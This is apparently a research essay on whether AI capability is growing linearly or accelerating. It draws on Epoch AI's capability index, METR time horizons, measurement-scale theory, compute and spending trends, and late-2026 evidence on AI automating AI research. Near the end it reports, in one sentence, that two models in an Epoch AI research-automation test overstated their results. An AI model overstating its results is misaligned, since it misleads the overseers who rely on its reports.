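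| Model | Released | ECI score | Value of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

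A straight line fits the scores of all 13 models closely, and the largest miss, for GPT-5 Pro, is about 2 points. But each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. So a gentle curve over these 21 months would be hard to tell apart from a straight line.

### Eight curves and four measures

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from April, the group therefore compared curves by how well they predicted models that they had not yet seen. It used four measures of capability:

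- The ECI, with a result for GPT-3.5 that extends the data back to March 2022.
- METR's 50% time horizon from Time Horizon 1.1, converted to its natural logarithm.
- A mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from several benchmarks with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI.
- An index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve machine-learning problems.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

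| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace is constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | The level and the pace can both change with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a breakpoint | The pace changes at most once, at a date taken from the data |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
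| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The pace multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The test uses the logarithms of time horizons, so the single line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means doubling times that keep getting shorter. Epoch AI did not test linear growth in hours, which METR had already found to fit poorly.

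For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the data before a cut-off date and calculated their errors on the data after it. It then added one more observation to the data used for fitting and repeated the process. The first cut-off was late enough to give every curve at least four or five data points. It was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI had chosen in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

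The result might depend on which models count as the frontier, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also removed single observations, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would rank first. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

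The single line did not perform best on the ECI, time horizons or mathematics. Across those three measures, the best performer was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models bring a one-off jump and then progress about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The single line performed best on WeirdML V2, possibly because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Another possible explanation is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

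These results are strong evidence against one constant pace since 2023 on the first three measures. For time horizons, they are evidence against a constant doubling time, and so against ordinary exponential growth as well as linear growth in hours. They do not show which faster curve is right, because several curves that bend upwards also predicted each of the three measures well. The choice of curve matters for a forecast to 2050, since the ECI now rises at a steady pace if it follows two straight lines but becomes infinite if it follows a hyperbola.

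Epoch AI's test was a search for acceleration and included no curve that levels off gradually. Epoch AI restricted the log-augmented line, the quadratic, the power law and the exponential so that they could not bend downwards. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could represent a slowdown, and only as a change from one straight line to another.

The winning pair of lines could not have helped a forecaster in mid-2024 either, because there were no public reasoning models to fit. The non-reasoning line from the September analysis, extended to November 2026, reaches only about 146, while the record that month was 174. The line does not reach 174 until early 2031. Straight lines fitted to each era describe the past well, but a forecast for 2050 also needs some idea of how often new eras begin and how much each one changes the slope.

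The cause of the 2024 acceleration is also uncertain. Within a few months, developers began to have their models write out reasoning steps, to use more computing power when answering, and to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A test that only separates models into two groups cannot show which of these changes mattered. All three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer and provide the reward automatically. AI may have improved at a different pace on work that is harder to check.

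### Has the line held in late 2026?

Epoch AI's reasoning line ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to September 1, the line reached 165.2, but the highest score by then was still Fable 5's 162.5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 overall, with 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering. The level of the frontier therefore depends on the subject, even at a single point in time.

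On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The trend line gives 167.9 for that day, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164.4 to 173.9, so the new score is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line.

Some of that lead may come from a change in the measurement. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a way to estimate uncertainty better. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, but *The Epoch Brief* puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, 3 points higher than Lee did. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar increase, removing it would leave the model about 3 points above the old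 line, well inside the interval.

Bogaart and colleagues call the record "just one data point", but a few more months of results could settle whether the slope has changed. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, although they assumed a single, sudden change. A higher score also does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI to the two models that top the index, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

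There is stronger evidence of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured the change on the AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, and thought that AI probably caused much of it but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The doubling would therefore come on top of most of the 2024 acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

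The shape of the change at Anthropic is also uncertain. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at the company's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the scores well. If that is the right shape, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9-fold, and the rest is a one-time gain. But time horizons still grow faster than exponentially if each straight segment is steeper than the last.

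## Does the shape depend on the scale used to measure capability?

The ECI and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models over the same years, yet one gives a nearly straight line and the other an exponential. The two charts are compatible because the ECI behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI and also fitted a formula that converts one measure into the other:

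time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Here C is a model's capability in the paper's own units, before Epoch AI stretched the scale to its present range. The paper fits the formula to about 60% of the models and checks it on the rest. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

In these units GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. The formula gives them horizons of 4, 30 and 181 minutes. The horizon therefore grows by 26 minutes from GPT-4 to o1-mini and by 151 minutes from o1-mini to GPT-5.

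The two methods also share an equation. In METR's curve, the log-odds of success equal β(ln h − ln t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. In Epoch AI's, they equal s(C − D), where C is the model's ability and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. If C is ln h and D is ln t, the equations have the same form. Both methods infer an ability from the log-odds of success, and METR then takes the exponential to express it in minutes. The shared equation doesn't show whether capability itself grows like the ability or like the minutes.

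### What an interval scale would settle

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) discusses AI tests using the four types of measurement scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946. A nominal scale only names categories. An ordinal scale ranks things, like finishing positions in a race. An interval scale also makes differences comparable, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which makes multiples meaningful, so 20 kg is twice as heavy as 10 kg, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

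*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines each type of scale by the changes that leave its structure intact. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes keep straight lines straight and curves curved, so whether growth is linear has a definite answer on an interval scale. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order, including taking logarithms, which can turn an exponential into a straight line. Saying that capability has doubled requires a ratio scale.

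Some critics conclude that we can't tell whether AI progress is linear or exponential, because no existing measure is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Each of the four kinds of measure in common use fails to meet this standard for a different reason.

### Benchmark scores and Elo ratings

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) uses FrontierMath, a set of about 300 problems, to show that percentage scores are not a good unit of capability. A rise of 20 percentage points could mean that a model has become better at mathematics in general, or that it has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. It can even be unclear which of two models is better, for example if one solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones, while the other solves 60% and 5%. Vaintrob accepts such scores for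 loose rankings and milestones, but not for extending trend lines.

Elo ratings in chess do have a consistent unit. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 at any level of play. But the same progress can still be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The chess programs in Moravec's article gained about 46 points a year, so their ratings grew linearly while their odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, multiplying by 1.3 each year. Odds of winning also aren't quite the same as skill. The best chess engines practically never lose to people, partly because they never blunder, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

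### How the link function sets the size of an ECI unit

The ECI has the form of an interval scale. Ho and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and adjusting the slopes to match. Those are the changes an interval scale allows.

The relative size of intervals on the capability scale, however, comes from the link function, the formula that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. With the logistic function and a slope of 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A rise in score from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three.

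The sizes differ with other link functions. The table compares the logistic function with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and with the Cauchy curve, which approaches those limits much more slowly than the logistic function does. In each column, the unit is the rise from 27% to 50%.

| Rise in score | Logistic | Cut-off straight line | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
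| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.31 | 4.6 |

The cut-off line fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic function: Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic. The choice of function probably affects the overall trend less than the table suggests. The three functions agree in the middle of a benchmark's range and differ near its ends. Because the ECI combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty, most gains in capability fall near the middle of at least one of them. A different link function would change the capability estimates for individual models but probably leave the overall trend nearly as straight.

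The more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and slope. Suppose someone replaced every capability C with e^C and redrew each benchmark's curve so that every model kept its predicted score. The new scale would fit the data equally well, but linear progress would become exponential. Only the assumption that the curves share a shape rules out this change of scale, and there is no strong reason for tests of coding, science and creative writing to share one.

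Benchmark designers also adapt their tests to current models. In 2024 and early 2025 they released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers train reasoning models for. If the newer tests separate those models more sharply than older tests would, part of the acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests.

Ho and colleagues checked in two ways whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of trials, close to the 0.55 for the full set. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publicity with those they do not. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. These results make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks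 or heavy optimisation produced the trend, but they would not reveal a drift that all the newer benchmarks share.

### Minutes of human work

Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons because they have natural units and a true zero. But a task that takes people twice as long need not require twice the capability. After METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, it estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

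One explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Someone who knows a method can solve a problem in minutes, while someone who has to learn it first may need weeks. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time, then steady AI progress in difficulty appears as exponential growth when capability is measured in human time. The exponential growth would then come partly from how much longer people take on harder tasks.

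METR's timings are consistent with this explanation. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of attempts take within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a model in which such differences multiply fits the timings reasonably well. This evidence is indirect because it compares different people on the same task, while the explanation requires a pattern across tasks.

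Minutes may still be a better unit than log-odds for some purposes, such as estimating the cost of the work that AI could take over, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Epoch AI similarly says that even if its own index, the ECI, is linear in capability, other things people care about need not be linear in the ECI.

The number of minutes also depends on how METR fits its curve. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as though the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source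 of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In METR's method, the log-odds of success are linear in the logarithm of human time t, following α − β log₂ t, where α reflects the system's ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that never falls. The shape of f is estimated from the data and is the same for all 26 systems.

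A fuller version lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests and lets related tasks vary together. It also accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts. When a system tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold rise in the horizon within that range is a much smaller step than one beyond it.

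To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Both versions were more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build in exponential growth over time. They also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's chart, which has a logarithmic axis, is therefore very nearly a chart of ability in log-odds, and progress looks about as straight on that scale as it does in METR's chart.

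The tasks run only up to about 30 hours, and the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again beyond that. Even if ability keeps improving at the same pace, horizons will rise sharply if longer tasks differ little in difficulty, and grow more slowly if difficulty rises more steeply with length.

### What changes when the scale changes

The choice of scale doesn't affect past dates at which AI became able to do a task. If a task's threshold is T and AI capability at time t is m(t), rescaling with an increasing function g changes these to g(T) and g(m(t)). Capability still reaches the threshold on the same day, because m(t) ≥ T exactly when g(m(t)) ≥ g(T).

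The choice of scale does affect forecasts, because forecasters tend to extend straight lines, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose that AI's horizon is 8 hours in 2026 and 16 hours in 2027, and that the target is a task that takes a person 160 hours, about a month of work. A forecaster who works in hours adds 8 hours a year and expects AI to reach the target in 2045. One who works in logarithms expects the horizon to double every year and reach the target in 2030, after 4.3 doublings. They agree on the measurements and the target but disagree about whether the horizon or its logarithm will keep rising steadily.

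An index that gains 5 points per doubling also gives 2030, because it is a rescaled logarithm. A scale that measures difficulty might give a different date. For example, if every doubling beyond 16 hours were twice as big a step for AI as the doubling from 8 to 16, the remaining 3.3 doublings would take 6.6 years and the date would move to between 2033 and 2034.

On METR's scale, an AI that can do every human task at least half the time has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, but a straight line on an ability scale could reach the same skill level at a finite date. Some forecasters therefore assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 92% as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.92) = 50 months.

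The forum post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* shows how much a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends on this assumption. The model has a setting for how much easier each doubling gets. Changing it from 0.92 to 1, which means no easier, moved the predicted date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. The post also questions whether the horizon would ever become infinite. Long tasks are usually harder than short ones, and they also have more steps. Any AI, however clever, would eventually fail on a long enough task if it had even a small chance of a fatal mistake at each step.

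Past data do not show which shape future growth will take. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves, including one with a ceiling, and all four matched METR's recent results about equally well. The three curves without a ceiling gave average dates within ten months of one another for reaching a one-month horizon, but up to 31 months apart for reaching a 125-year horizon.

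### Choosing a scale for a forecast

A forecaster can use any scale on which the target tasks have known positions and past forecasts have worked, without knowing which scale of capability is the true one or whether there is one.

The ECI is weak at showing where real-world tasks fall on its scale. Epoch AI can convert an ECI score into expected results on particular benchmarks, but nobody has worked out what score an AI needs to run a payroll department. Ho and colleagues ask what tasks a system could do if it were ahead of today's best models by twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they don't answer the question.

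Time horizons are easier to use, because a forecaster can time people at the target task or ask experts how long it takes. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. An error that large is tolerable on a logarithmic scale. If the 160-hour task in the example took 640 hours, the logarithmic forecast would move from 2030 to 2032, while the forecast in hours would move from 2045 to 2105. Tasks of the same length still vary in difficulty, and when Moss allowed for this, the dates for 80% success on month-long tasks moved back by 11 to 20 months.

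*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) shows how to check a scale's forecasting record. The study compared several methods on benchmarks with known results, then used the best one to forecast three other benchmarks. A scale in hours does badly on this kind of test, since a straight line from 2023 to early 2025 fell far short of the horizons METR measured later that year. The ECI does better. When Ho and colleagues extended its trend from September 2024, they only slightly underestimated the following year's models, even though they deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models arrived.

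Such a test works only if the scale stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and that testing procedures also changed. A good record over one year is also weak evidence for extending a line another 24 years, to 2050.

Forecasting the order in which AI will become able to do tasks requires much less than forecasting the years. Vaintrob suggests judging benchmarks partly by how well they predict that order, which stays the same however the scale is relabelled. A forecaster with a reliable ranking of tasks by difficulty could predict which ones AI will manage first, even without knowing when.

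## What would make capability grow linearly, and what could bend the line?

Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, but two years of data is too little to tell whether it will keep doing so until 2050. That depends on what produces the line. The best available explanation is that computing power grows exponentially but brings steeply diminishing returns in AI capability. The two effects offset each other, so capability rises by about the same amount each year.

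### A straight line from exponential inputs

The explanation relies on effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips.

Suppose that every equal gain in capability, C, requires effective compute, E, to grow by the same multiple. Going from 1 unit to 10 then brings the same gain as going from 10 to 100. Leaving out a constant, the relationship is

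C = k ln E,

where k sets the size of the gain. Suppose also that effective compute grows exponentially, so that E = E₀·e^(gt). Substituting the second formula into the first gives

C = k ln E₀ + kgt.

The first term never changes, so capability rises by kg every year.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, contrast this case with one in which capability grows in proportion to effective compute, and therefore exponentially. They consider both outcomes possible, as well as anything in between. Part of the difference depends only on the scale used to measure capability, since the same models can fit the first case on the ECI and nearly fit the second on METR's time horizon.

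Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the ECI scores of the best reasoning models have risen by about 14 points a year. Under the first rule, a tenfold increase in effective compute would therefore raise ECI scores by roughly 14 points, and a doubling would raise them by about 4.

This calculation is partly circular. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed score, so rising scores help to determine both C and E. The physical computing power used in the largest training runs can be measured without those scores. It has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, yet the ECI's slope roughly doubled in 2024. Either algorithms began to improve faster or each proportional increase in compute began to add more capability. The derivation explains why progress might follow a straight line between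 such changes, but it does not determine how steep the line will be or how long it will last.

Capability grows linearly only if effective compute, E, grows exponentially. If E instead grows linearly, as E₀ + ct, capability follows k ln(E₀ + ct), and its yearly gain shrinks towards zero. For example, if E starts at 1 and grows by 9 a year, and each tenfold increase still adds 14 points, capability gains 14 points in the first year, 3.9 in the second and 2.4 in the third. After 24 years it has gained 33 points, compared with 336 if E had grown tenfold every year.

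### What keeps effective compute growing

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three parts. The logarithms of the three growth factors add up to g, so each part accounts for a definite share of the line's slope.

| Input | Growth per year | Share of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% |
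| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 45% |
| All three together | 11.25-fold | 100% |

They round the total down to tenfold. The figure for algorithms is especially uncertain, and they cite another estimate of about sixfold. Computing power per dollar has improved at about this rate for six decades, but the estimates for spending and algorithms, which account for more than four-fifths of the slope, cover only about one decade.

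Spending is likely to reach a limit first. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts purchases of NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024 at about $100 billion. If purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, they would exceed the world's entire economic output, about $110 trillion, by around 2032.

Electricity gives a similar date. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so their consumption could grow 67-fold before they used all of it. If chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper, electricity use rises in line with spending, and 67-fold growth takes less than five years. Even if AI accounted for only a tenth of data centres' electricity use in 2024, it would need all the world's electricity by about 2031. Doubling the world's supply would postpone that date by only nine months.

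These are outer limits, and growth will probably slow before it reaches them, because investors want returns and power stations take years to build. Genewein and colleagues add other obstacles, including chip supply chains, suitable sites for data centres and the speed at which data moves between chips. They list possible remedies, including revenue from AI itself, but leave open how much each obstacle will matter.

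Slower growth in spending would slow capability growth but not stop it. If spending stopped growing in 2032 and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and capability would rise at 62% of its earlier pace. A forecast that assumed the full pace until 2050 would then overestimate capability in that year by about seven years of progress at today's pace.

### Has spending already turned linear?

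Erdil argued in April 2025 that the slowdown might already be visible. NVIDIA's annualised revenue (four times its quarterly revenue) had grown by about $20 billion every quarter since the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. He used this revenue to estimate roughly when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely, which he estimated earns people $20 trillion a year worldwide. Revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it grew exponentially, but would take centuries if it grew linearly. Erdil thought the linear forecast was clearly too pessimistic, and his own median estimate was about 20 years.

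NVIDIA's revenue stayed at or slightly below his straight line for two more quarters and then rose above it. The company reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025 and $68.1 billion a year later, when the line was at about $59 billion. That was growth of 73%, close to the previous year's 78% and above the 51% the line implied. Over those two years, exponential growth describes the company's sales better than linear growth.

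Revenue at the companies that build the leading models grew even faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that it rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd warns that Anthropic's growth may slow towards OpenAI's rate once it can no longer win customers from OpenAI. He found that the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but in the meantime each dollar buys less computing.

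Erdil's broader warning still holds despite these figures, because fast growth in a new industry can end abruptly. Internet companies' combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about ten times. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

Even if NVIDIA's revenue grew only linearly, capability would still grow faster than the logarithm of time, because each dollar would buy more computing power every year and algorithms would keep improving. The greater threat to linear growth in capability is that algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. Erdil argues that researchers need large experiments to discover the most important improvements, and that many of these improvements work only in large models. If he is right, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, which contributes most to the slope. In the extreme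 case where only chip prices kept improving, capability would rise at 17% of its present pace.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The line could also bend upwards. AI systems already write code, run experiments and find bugs for the people who build their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers see AI's growing role in companies' research as a sign that full automation of AI research is on the way. Better AI would then speed up research, which would produce better AI sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

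A loop of this kind need not lead to faster-than-exponential growth. A standard model from growth economics shows when it does. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

c·R^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When people do the research, A can keep growing at a constant rate only if R keeps rising. Once AI does all of it, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and there are three cases:

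- If λ is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth is hyperbolic.
- If λ equals β, A grows exponentially and capability keeps rising in a straight line.
- If λ is less than β, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows.

The third case is less pessimistic if the supply of chips also keeps growing exponentially. When computing power grows at rate h, the growth rate of A eventually settles at the constant λh/(β − λ). Capability could therefore still grow linearly after research is fully automated, although the slope could be very different from before.

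The model leaves out experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers must wait for large training runs to finish, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing without limit. They expect such frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but they do not know when the frictions would start to slow growth. If new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, progress might be limited to the pace of empirical science.

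In the AI Futures Project's model, which starts by extending METR's time-horizon trend, slower growth in compute and labour bends the trend down, and the automation of research bends it up. The model treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. After AI overtakes the best human researchers at both, the outcome depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With one creator's settings from late 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 43% chance that it would within three years. Erdil is more sceptical. He gave about a 10% chance that, over the following decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled.

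Partial automation has a much smaller effect. Todd cites estimates that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in spring 2026. Because progress also requires computing power, he reckons this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The researchers' own estimates of their productivity gain were much higher, with a geometric mean of four times, but Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace. If the relationship behind Todd's figures holds for larger gains, researchers would have to be about six times as productive to double the pace.

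### The evidence from late 2026

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had worked less than the human staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

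These figures measure effort, and a company can spend more on agents without making faster progress. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown significantly by then. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help are more informative (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

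| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Applying the kind of curve METR uses to the four percentages suggests that this length doubled every 2.5 to 4.6 months, about the pace that METR and Epoch AI measured for time horizons after the 2024 acceleration. The agents are therefore improving quickly at AI research, but these figures don't show that the improvement is speeding up. The figures are also rough, because OpenAI estimated the human times and researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

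Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This unevenness limits the gain from automation. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would be only twice as fast. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

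Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

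The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view the following month. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he describes recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and he gives no measurement. His remark and the October report could both be right. If research is becoming harder, a lab may need increasing help from AI to keep its index rising at the same rate. The steady index is better evidence than the remark about whether growth is linear, although it covers only one company.

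An Epoch AI test from October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, suggests that AI is still weak at inventing new methods. Epoch AI asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. The test covers only one task, but it measures the ability that matters most for full automation, which counts of code and experiments don't measure.

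The main evidence on the other side is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. By Todd's figures, AI would have had to make the company's researchers about six times as productive to cause all of that increase, which is more than the researchers' own average estimate in the spring. Newer models may have helped more than those available then, and larger training runs may explain some of the increase. The combined evidence suggests that AI is speeding up parts of AI research at every leading lab, but that by late 2026 only Anthropic had measured a large effect on overall progress.

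### Why the forces would have to cancel until 2050

A constant rate of progress until 2050 would require the upward and downward forces to offset each other for twenty-four years. Spending cannot keep contributing its share, because growing 2.5-fold a year for that long would multiply it by more than three billion.

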